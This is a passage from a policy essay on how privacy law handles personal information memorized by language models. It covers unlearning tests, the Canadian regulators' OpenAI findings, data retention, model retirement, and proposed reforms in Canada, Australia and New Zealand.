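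A model can also pass a test of forgetting by becoming worse in general. In one series of tests, four of seven settings of a gradient-ascent method brought the average membership score close to 0.5. But all four made the model's perplexity at least 12 times as high on records it was supposed to retain. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and Gulati and Wunder allowed it to increase by 10%.

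They therefore required each model to pass all three checks. The membership score had to be between 0.45 and 0.55. The model's loss on the deleted records had to move at least half as far as retraining would have moved it, while its loss on the retained records changed little. Perplexity could rise by no more than 10%. The retrained models passed, but none of the three approximate methods did in any setting tested. The models were small, and the researchers don't claim that every approximate method must fail, but the checks give a regulator a practical standard. A developer could retrain for a sample of deletion requests to confirm that its test works, then use the test to judge a method that needs less computation.

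This standard is realistic only for fine-tuning, because nobody will retrain a large chatbot to check a test. Newer proposals aim to make checking part of the method. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) introduces GapWiden, which adjusts a model after unlearning, and GapVeil, which rejects unsuitable answers while the model is running. It evaluates both partly on how easy the results are to audit. Screening answers, as GapVeil does, suppresses information without removing it from the model, even if the result is easy to audit.

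### What the Canadian regulators asked OpenAI to do

The Canadian regulators recommended that OpenAI "untrain" its models on information about people in Canada that the company had collected without consent, or demonstrate why it could not. OpenAI replied that reversing the training is not currently feasible because, by its account, each document's influence spreads through the weights without leaving a record.

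That explains well why OpenAI can't calculate and subtract the effect of the seller's post, but not why it can't try approximate unlearning, which needs no such record. Gradient ascent, for example, needs only the post itself, and OpenAI has kept its training data. The stronger argument against approximate unlearning is that it leaves traces and damages other knowledge, but the regulators mention no experiments with it in their account of OpenAI's reply. They would have enforced the recommendation better by asking for test results than by accepting a description of how training works.

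When OpenAI accepts a deletion request, it stops the person's verified details from appearing in ChatGPT's answers and filters them out of future training runs. It may refuse a public figure's request, particularly if the information is part of the person's public "persona", such as a subject they have often spoken about. The regulators did not have enough evidence to judge whether this process was appropriate.

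The remedy could work fairly well for the bicycle seller, who can prove control of the phone number. OpenAI can then search for the exact number and keep most copies out of the next model. John Smith gets neither the filter nor the exclusion, because his name is common and the data contains no unique identifier for him. The regulators called this problematic because OpenAI had collected the information without a lawful basis.

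All four regulators found that OpenAI had not let people withdraw consent and have their information deleted. The federal office then considered the complaint conditionally resolved. It reasoned that masking would reduce the need for deletion requests, and that OpenAI's measures together gave people an adequate way to request deletion from outputs and training datasets. This conclusion did not cover the weights, and OpenAI's listed commitments do not include untraining.

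Filtering future training runs also helps only if the next model is trained from scratch. If a developer instead continues training an old model, the new one may retain what the old one memorized. The regulators seem to have anticipated this, because their recommendation defined new models as those not based on earlier ones.

### Keeping the raw data

OpenAI's retention of its scraped text was a separate breach. During the investigation, the company deleted conversations within 30 days after a user closed an account, with a few exceptions, and kept conversations used for training for up to three years. But it had no retention schedule for raw web data, which it kept for as long as it needed to train successive models.

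OpenAI argued that it needed to keep the data to repeat training runs under different settings, to investigate what had affected a model, and to improve its filters. The regulators replied that keeping information too long increases the harm if someone steals it. The raw files could include material that OpenAI later filtered out, such as pages from sites that compile people's details.

OpenAI has since adopted a formal policy of moving datasets to a secure archive when it no longer needs them for training or for repeating experiments. Only a few employees can open the archive, which OpenAI keeps as a historical record for scientific integrity. The federal office accepted that this may be reasonable if OpenAI doesn't use archived data to develop models, moves datasets there promptly, continues to honour people's rights over them and regularly reviews whether it still needs them.

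That acceptance covers only "future datasets collected lawfully", and OpenAI's commitment has the same limit. This leaves unclear what should happen to the older datasets, and by when. Those datasets probably include the seller's post, and the regulators found that OpenAI had collected them unlawfully.

Quebec's regulator did not accept the archive. Quebec law requires a business to destroy information once the original purpose has ended, or to anonymize it for a serious and legitimate purpose. The regulator recommended that OpenAI either tell ChatGPT users specifically about the archive or destroy or anonymize the information, and it considered the complaint unresolved.

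A New Zealand developer would have a better argument for keeping an archive, because IPP 10 lets an agency use information for research if it won't publish the information in a form that could identify anyone. An Australian developer would have to show that it still needed the archive for a purpose that APP 6 allows.

Deleting everything would also disadvantage the people concerned. Without the raw data, the developer could not show the seller which posts it had used, or test whether the model still favoured the seller's number. Even to exclude the seller's details from future training, OpenAI has to keep them on a list. A small, restricted file of deletion requests is much easier to justify than a permanent copy of the web.

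### Retiring a model

The federal office took OpenAI's retirement of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 into account when it accepted the company's approach to disclosure. Retirement can protect more people than unlearning because it stops anyone from querying the model to extract personal details such as phone numbers. It protects people who failed OpenAI's identity check, people who never knew they were in the training data, and people whose details no test had found. The developer also doesn't have to show that it removed each detail while preserving everything else.

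If the developer keeps the weights, taking a model out of service only suppresses the personal information in it. Deleting every copy of the weights would fully remove that information, and it requires no new research. OpenAI's retention commitments cover datasets but do not mention the weights of retired models.

If a model's weights contain personal information, the case for deleting them is strongest after the model is retired, because the company no longer needs them to run its service. It might still want them to reproduce earlier research or investigate a complaint. Under Principle 4.5.2 of Canada's PIPEDA, organizations should set minimum and maximum retention periods, and a developer could set these for old models as it does for customer records.

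Retirement is also slow, and the developer chooses the date. Someone who complains the week after a model's launch may have to wait years with only a filter for protection. Ordering a developer to withdraw a model for one person would usually go too far. Bogen and colleagues think that requiring deletion of a whole model after a single request would be an extreme reading even of Europe's right to erasure. As a reasonable compromise, the developer could collect deletion requests, apply them all to the next model it trains from scratch, and commit to a date for deleting the old one.

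The replacement model may memorize the seller's number again if the masking tool misses it. Developers also often train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Xiong and colleagues think this could pass on memorized text, although they found no formal study of it. If a developer retired GPT-3.5 but distilled a new model from it, the new model might therefore retain some of the text GPT-3.5 had memorized.

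### Weights that other people already have

Retiring a model does not work once the public has downloaded its weights, because the developer can't withdraw those copies. It also can't make the people who hold them use its filters. It can only take down the file and publish a new version.

Publishing a corrected version could draw attention to the people who asked for deletion. Gulati and Wunder compared models before and after retraining and measured how much the loss on each record had changed. This separated deleted records from retained ones almost perfectly, with an AUC above 0.99. They estimate that if one record in a hundred had been deleted, between 37% and 79% of the records flagged as deleted would be correctly identified. An attacker would need both versions of the model and a list of candidate records. If the model was downloadable, anyone who kept the old file would already have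 the earlier version.

The comparison worked even though the retraining had properly removed the records. For a model fine-tuned on patients' files, it could reveal both that someone had been a patient and that they had asked the clinic to delete their records. The test used small fine-tuned models, so a single forum post removed from a huge pre-training set would probably be much harder to detect.

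People who hold copies of a model may also have duties if the weights contain personal information. If a Melbourne company covered by the Australian Act learned of the seller's complaint, it might have to replace its copy with the corrected version, since that would be a reasonable step and usually inexpensive. But the developer may not know who downloaded the model, and the company may never hear that a new version exists.

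## Do regulators need stronger powers or more specific laws?

The OpenAI case suggests that regulators need better ways to verify AI companies' claims more than they need AI-specific privacy laws. Canadian investigators applied the country's general privacy principles to ChatGPT without amendment, but they never examined its systems. A few specific rules would still help, especially on whether a model's weights can contain personal information and what a developer must do if it can't remove that information. Bills under consideration in Canada and Australia would add rights to deletion but also make it easier to train on public web pages without consent.

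### How the Canadian regulators got their evidence

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada began investigating OpenAI in April 2023, after someone complained that the company had used their personal information without consent. A month later, the office replaced that case with a joint investigation by four regulators, who published their findings three years after that. By then OpenAI had retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the federal office based its acceptance largely on safeguards that the company had applied only to later models, which the regulators had not assessed.

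Most of the evidence came from OpenAI. Its lawyers sent written descriptions of its safeguards and the results of its internal tests, and investigators interviewed several employees in San Francisco, in Gatineau and online. The investigators also tested ChatGPT themselves between November 2023 and May 2024, but only as ordinary users. When they asked to examine OpenAI's systems, the company refused, citing security, confidentiality and operational concerns.

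Regulators can reasonably rely on a company's statements when they count against it. OpenAI acknowledged that it collects, uses and discloses personal information, and the regulators accepted this as proof. The company's reassurances needed more scrutiny. The findings end with a list of its current safeguards, which includes tokenization, on the theory that a model never receives personal information in its original identifying format. But software can turn tokens back into text, which is how ChatGPT produces readable answers, so tokenizing a phone number does almost nothing to protect it.

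Access could have settled more important questions. Suppose the investigators had drawn 2,000 identifiers at random from OpenAI's scraped text and checked how many the masking tool caught. If it caught 98%, the estimate would be accurate to within about 0.6 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That is precise enough to easily distinguish OpenAI's figure from the 49–85% that Uppala measured for the published version of the tool on English-language or mixed text. OpenAI could also have run the tool on pages that the regulators chose from Common Crawl, which is public, without letting anyone into its systems.

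The investigators would have needed more cooperation to test for memorization. They would have had to know which passages the models were trained on and see the token probabilities, which ChatGPT does not show its users.

### Following up on OpenAI's promises

The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its provincial counterparts recognized that OpenAI's commitments differ in many ways from their recommendations. The dates below are counted from the findings of 6 May 2026.

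| What OpenAI promised | Due | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|
| A blog post for Canadians about its privacy practices | 6 May | Yes |
| A plainer explanation of where its training data comes from | 6 August | Yes |
| A notice about training for people who use ChatGPT without an account | 6 August | Yes |
| More readable data exports, with advice on how to challenge them | 6 November | Yes |
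| A test of refusals to give the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives | 6 November | Partly, by asking ChatGPT |
| A report on the controls over archived training data | 6 November | No |

OpenAI must send the regulators quarterly reports, with corroborating evidence, until it has met every commitment. It did not promise to publish the reports, so the public may not learn whether it met each deadline. Most of the commitments that outsiders can check concern what OpenAI tells people. Even with perfect reports on all six commitments, the regulators would not know how much personal information the current models have memorized.

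### What regulators can order

Canada's federal Privacy Commissioner cannot order a company to do anything. After the Commissioner reports on a complaint, the Commissioner or the complainant can apply to the Federal Court, which considers the matter anew and can order changes and award damages. A negotiated outcome is probably attractive to the Commissioner, who would otherwise have to prove the case again in court with evidence that the company controls.

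| Regulator | Binding orders | Financial penalties |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, federal | Only through the Federal Court | None for breaching the principles; fines up to C$100,000 for a few offences, such as obstructing an investigation |
| Quebec | Yes | Up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
| British Columbia and Alberta | Yes | Fines up to C$100,000 for certain offences |
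| Australia | Yes, by a determination that the courts can enforce | A$50 million or more for the most serious breaches, imposed by a court |
| New Zealand | Yes, by a compliance notice that a tribunal can enforce | Fines up to NZ$10,000 for certain offences |

The OpenAI case is a reason not to expect too much from the power to issue orders. The Alberta and British Columbia regulators concluded that OpenAI had not obtained consent for its scraped data and could not obtain it, but in their findings they recommended changes rather than ordering them. An order that fully applied their conclusion might have required OpenAI to stop offering, in both provinces, models trained on that data. Quebec's regulator left open the possibility of issuing orders later.

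Using the power can also be slow. The three provincial regulators ordered Clearview AI, the facial recognition company, to stop collecting images of their residents in December 2021, and the company was still challenging an order in 2026.

Better powers to investigate might make more difference. PIPEDA already lets the Commissioner summon witnesses, demand records and enter business premises, but those powers are hard to use when the premises and servers are in the United States. It is also unclear whether a power to examine records covers running tests on a model.

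Australia is considering a power that seems to fit this problem much better. The Attorney-General's Department has proposed letting the Information Commissioner require anyone able to assist an investigation to give reasonable help, including access to systems and accounts. Refusing could lead to a civil penalty. The listed defences include legal professional privilege, the protection of journalists' sources, and cases where compliance is impossible or unreasonable. Confidentiality and operational inconvenience, two of OpenAI's reasons, are not on the list, though a company could argue that a particular request was unreasonable. The department has not yet published draft wording for the power.

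### Developers in other countries

PIPEDA covers a foreign organization that has a "real and substantial connection" to Canada. The regulators found that OpenAI had one because it had Canadian users and paying subscribers, applied its terms of service to them, and sent personal information back and forth across the border. They cited *A.T. v. Globe24h.com*, a case about a Romanian website that republished Canadian court decisions. The Federal Court held in that case that PIPEDA can apply to a company with no physical presence in Canada.

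Quebec's regulator went further. It reasoned that an invasion of privacy happens where the person lives, and that this was enough to connect the case to the province. On that reasoning, Quebec's law might cover a developer that scraped a Montreal bicycle seller's posts, even if the developer offered no product there.

Australia's Act covers foreign companies that carry on business in the country. In 2021 the Information Commissioner ordered Clearview to stop collecting images of people in Australia and to destroy those it had. In 2023 a tribunal upheld the main conclusions, finding that Clearview carried on business in Australia partly because its crawler repeatedly gathered images from servers there. A language model developer that crawls Australian websites could be covered for the same reason. A company can also carry on business in New Zealand without an office there.

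Enforcement is harder abroad. In August 2024 Australia's Privacy Commissioner, Carly Kind, said further action against Clearview was not warranted at the time, although the order still stood. OpenAI has stronger reasons to cooperate with regulators than Clearview did, because it has many paying customers in all three countries. A developer that only publishes model weights for download might have no local customers, staff or assets that a regulator could reach.

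Kind also examined AI training inside Australia, after news reports in 2024 that the radiology company I-MED had shared patients' scans for that purpose. Her office made inquiries into what I-MED had given Annalise.ai, its joint venture with the AI company Harrison.ai. Between 2020 and 2022, I-MED had shared fewer than 30 million imaging studies, after removing text from the images, replacing identifiers with scrambled codes and shifting dates. Kind closed the inquiries in 2025 because she was satisfied that, apart from a very small number of errors, the data was de-identified well enough not to be personal information.

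The inquiry concerned the training data, not the model's outputs. If the scans are not personal information, the Act places few limits on what a company does with them. But Knolle and colleagues found that an attacker with enough resources could tell that unusual patients' records had been used in training. A regulator could reasonably ask for a test like theirs before closing such a case.

### General principles or specific rules

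The best evidence for general principles is that the regulators used statutes written long before ChatGPT to reach detailed conclusions about its training data, its answers and the rights of people named in those answers. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada*, Dufresne (2026) confirmed that the current laws apply to AI, though he also wants Parliament to update them.

Laws about a particular technology can become outdated quickly. Canada's Bill C-27, introduced in June 2022, included an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. ChatGPT appeared five months later, and the government then had to propose amendments to cover general-purpose AI. According to *Bill C-36* (2026), the law firm Fasken's analysis of the successor bill, the AI provisions attracted wide criticism and slowed the whole bill. Bill C-27 never passed, so the privacy reforms it contained were lost too.

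Critics of general principles can point to the same investigation. Four regulators examined the same facts. The one with the most flexible statute was satisfied, but Alberta's and British Columbia's found that their more explicit laws gave them less latitude. A flexible standard also makes it hard for a company to know in advance what it must do to comply. OpenAI learned that masking would support implied consent only after describing its masking tool to the regulator, and other developers still don't know how well their tools must perform.

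But the provincial rules that made the difference are general consent rules, which apply to a gym or a bank in the same way as to an AI developer. A legislature can therefore write specific laws without predicting the next technology. A law can still be too specific. If no developer of a large chatbot can meet a consent rule, and regulators do not issue orders to enforce it, the bicycle seller gets a finding that the developer broke the law but little protection.

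Specific wording is most useful where the general duties leave a question open. A duty to take "reasonable steps" can adapt as masking tools improve, but it doesn't settle whether a model's weights contain personal information.

### California and the European Union

California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the state's consumer privacy law to clarify that personal information can exist in many formats, including AI systems capable of outputting it. This is close to a test of whether the information can be recovered from the model, and it rules out the argument that model weights are only numbers and therefore not personal information.

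The amendment would do little for the bicycle seller, though. California's law excludes information a business reasonably believes the person lawfully made available to the general public, and the seller's advertisement would probably qualify. The right to deletion also covers only information the business collected from the person. The amendment helps more when a phone company fine-tunes a chatbot on its customers' chats. If a customer asked for deletion, the company could not refuse on the grounds that the law doesn't cover the model. It would still have to work out how to remove the information, because the amendment does not explain what deletion from a model requires.

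The European Commission took up that problem in the Digital Omnibus, which it proposed in November 2025. European regulators already accept that a model can contain personal data. As drafted, the proposal would confirm that a developer may rely on its legitimate interests to train AI on personal data, unless the rights of the people concerned override those interests. The developer would have to limit the data it selects, guard against disclosure of data left in the model and give people an unconditional right to object.

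The Commission proposed requiring developers to try to avoid collecting sensitive data, such as health information, and to remove any they later found, including in the model. If removal would take disproportionate effort, they would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from other people. Canada's federal regulator accepted a similar approach from OpenAI, but a company could not have known that in advance from reading PIPEDA. The proposal's weakness is that developers of large models would probably claim in most cases that removal takes disproportionate effort.

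### Canada's Bill C-36

The Government of Canada (2026) justified Bill C-36 partly by saying that the current law predates AI "at scale". The bill would replace PIPEDA's private-sector rules with a Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. It contains no separate AI law, and Fasken's summary mentions no rule about model weights. Several of its general provisions would still affect memorized information.

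The largest change would let an organization collect, use and disclose personal information without consent if it had a legitimate interest. Fasken identifies training on publicly accessible information as one of the problems that the wider exceptions address. The federal regulator would no longer need to find implied consent in the public's growing awareness of chatbots. In return, the developer would have to assess the privacy impact beforehand, identify foreseeable harms, reduce them, and give the regulator the assessment on request. Since researchers have shown that models leak personal details, a competent assessment would have to cover memorization. Investigators could then start with an assessment written before training instead of lawyers' letters written years later.

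The bill would also expand the definition of personal information to include "information that is inferred about the individual". This would probably cover a chatbot's guess at someone's religion or sexual orientation based on their name. It is less clear whether it would cover the false story that Arve Hjalmar Holmen was convicted of murder, because a model that invents a crime may not have inferred anything.

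People could ask an organization to dispose of their information. Fasken notes that an organization may refuse some requests to protect the accuracy or integrity of a service, but not when the information is about a child. A developer might rely on this exception by arguing that unlearning one adult's details would damage the rest of its model, and the experiments on unlearning would support that argument. Whether the exception applies would depend on whether it protects a service as a whole or only the service provided to the person making the request, who may not be a customer.

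A developer might also argue that its weights are anonymized and so outside the law. Under the bill, anonymizing information would mean changing it irreversibly and permanently so that there is "no reasonably foreseeable risk in the circumstances" of identifying anyone. That is easier to meet than Bill C-27's original standard, which allowed no possibility of identification. But if researchers can extract a person's name and phone number from a model, training has not anonymized those details, so the argument should fail for any memorized information that can be extracted.

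Enforcement would become tougher and less independent. The maximum administrative penalty would be C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and fines for the most serious offences could reach C$25 million or 5%. A new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would take over responsibility for the private sector from the Privacy Commissioner. The cabinet would appoint its members, and it would report through a minister. OpenMedia's campaign page *Fix Bill C-36* objects that this minister is also responsible for attracting AI investment. Fasken adds that the regulator would have to consider growth, competition and innovation when using its powers.

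The new body depends on a separate online harms bill, C-34, which has not passed either. Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026) reports that the new privacy law is not expected to take effect until about 2030. Until then, the federal office would have to supervise OpenAI's commitments under PIPEDA and could not fine the company for breaking them.

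### Australia's second round of reforms

Australia's government reviewed the Privacy Act in 2023 and received 116 proposals. Allens' *A new era for privacy* (2026) explains that a 2024 law dealt with 23 of them. One result was a right to sue for serious invasions of privacy, but only if they are intentional or reckless, so it would seldom help someone whose phone number a chatbot repeated by accident.

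The second round is in the Attorney-General's Department's consultation draft, *Privacy Amendment (Personal Data Protection) Bill 2026* (2026). It would define personal information as information that "relates to" a person, instead of information "about" them. The person would not have to be its main subject, but the connection could not be remote or trivial. This would weaken the argument, based on *Telstra*, that a model's weights are about how words follow one another and therefore not about the people whose details they contain.

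Under the draft, a company would disclose personal information whenever it made the information accessible to someone else, even unintentionally. Publishing weights from which anyone could extract the seller's number would seem to qualify. The draft would also treat a company as collecting information when it generates or derives that information and then records it.

The draft would loosen one important rule on scraping. A developer now needs consent to collect a forum member's post about epilepsy, even from a public page. The draft would remove this requirement for "publicly available" documents, which include social media posts and pages behind a free registration that any ordinary person could complete. The collection would still have to be fair and reasonable, given what people would expect, whether the developer could use less information, and the risk of harm. This test would apply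 to all personal information, sensitive or not. It would suit AI training better than a consent rule that developers probably break routinely, but the forum member would lose the strongest protection against scraping that the three national laws now offer.

The draft would also let people ask large digital platforms to destroy their information. To qualify, a platform would have to provide one of several kinds of online service and either belong to a corporate group with worldwide revenue of at least A$500 million or average 2.5 million monthly users in Australia. The kinds of service are broad enough that ChatGPT would probably be included. The right would cover information that the platform held before the law took effect.

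Suppose the bicycle seller used this right against the developer of a large chatbot. The developer would have to destroy the seller's post in its raw datasets, because deleting text from files is technically easy. For the weights of a model still in use, the developer could probably rely on an exception for cases where destruction is "unreasonable or impracticable due to technical impossibility or infeasibility". It would first have to take reasonable steps, and would have to prove that the exception applied. A regulator should therefore expect to see the results of an unlearning attempt, not just an explanation of how training works.

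The exception should not protect a retired model, because the developer can delete the file. The draft does not mention models, so a court would first have to accept that weights can hold personal information.

Two other provisions could put pressure on developers that keep unsearchable data. A new exception would let an organization refuse people access to their information when access is technically infeasible, but the department says the exception probably would not apply if the organization had deliberately designed its system to make access impossible. OpenAI describes the lack of an index in its datasets as a privacy safeguard, but an Australian regulator might see this as an obstacle that OpenAI created. Organizations would also have to take any steps needed to identify the personal information that they must protect or destroy. For a developer holding trillions of unsorted words,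 that duty could matter more than the right to erasure.

The main weakness of the right to erasure is its size thresholds. Information Age's *Australians to gain right to erasure under privacy reforms* reported the Greens' complaint that the right would apply to only "a tiny fraction" of the companies that collect Australians' data. The thresholds are a particular problem for memorized information because the right would usually not apply to a clinic or mid-sized company that fine-tunes a model on its own records, where the risk of memorization is high and retraining is fairly cheap. Both would still have to destroy information they no longer needed.

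The consultation closed in September, and Allens notes that the draft gives no date for the changes to take effect.

### New Zealand's missing penalties

New Zealand has no comparable bill, though its Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, has asked the government for one. He proposed five changes, including civil penalties, a right to erasure and tougher safeguards for automated decisions, according to MLex's *New Zealand privacy chief calls for stronger fines, controls on automated decision-making* (2025). In April he repeated the case for erasure to a parliamentary committee. Webster (2026) argued in *Submission on the Petition of Katja Feldtmann* that the right is now well established in Europe and the United Kingdom and would counter agencies' wish to keep ever more information for longer than they need it.

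A right to erasure would fill a gap for the bicycle seller, who now has to rely on IPP 9. That principle leaves the agency to decide, in the first instance, how long it needs the information. Under a right to erasure, the seller could ask for deletion directly and complain if the agency refused. Parliament would have to decide how the right applies to information in a model. If it copied Australia's exception for technical infeasibility, the right would cover the scraped files but usually not the weights of a model in use. Without an exception, one request could in theory require a developer to withdraw a chatbot.

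The lack of penalties weakens the rights that New Zealanders already have. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Privacy Act 2020 turns 5* contrasts New Zealand with Australia, where organizations that fail to protect personal information have faced multimillion-dollar penalties. In October 2025, for example, Australia's Federal Court ordered Australian Clinical Labs to pay A$5.8 million over a data breach. In a March 2025 survey by the office, three quarters of New Zealanders thought the Commissioner should be able to audit agencies and ask the courts for large fines.

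A developer that ignored a compliance notice in New Zealand would risk bad publicity and a tribunal case, but the maximum fine of NZ$10,000 is very small compared with the cost of compliance. Storing a searchable index of the web, for example, might cost roughly US$35,000 a month. Audits might help as much as larger fines, because a regulator that could inspect a company's training data and test its models would not have to wait for complaints from people who may never learn that a model has memorized their information.
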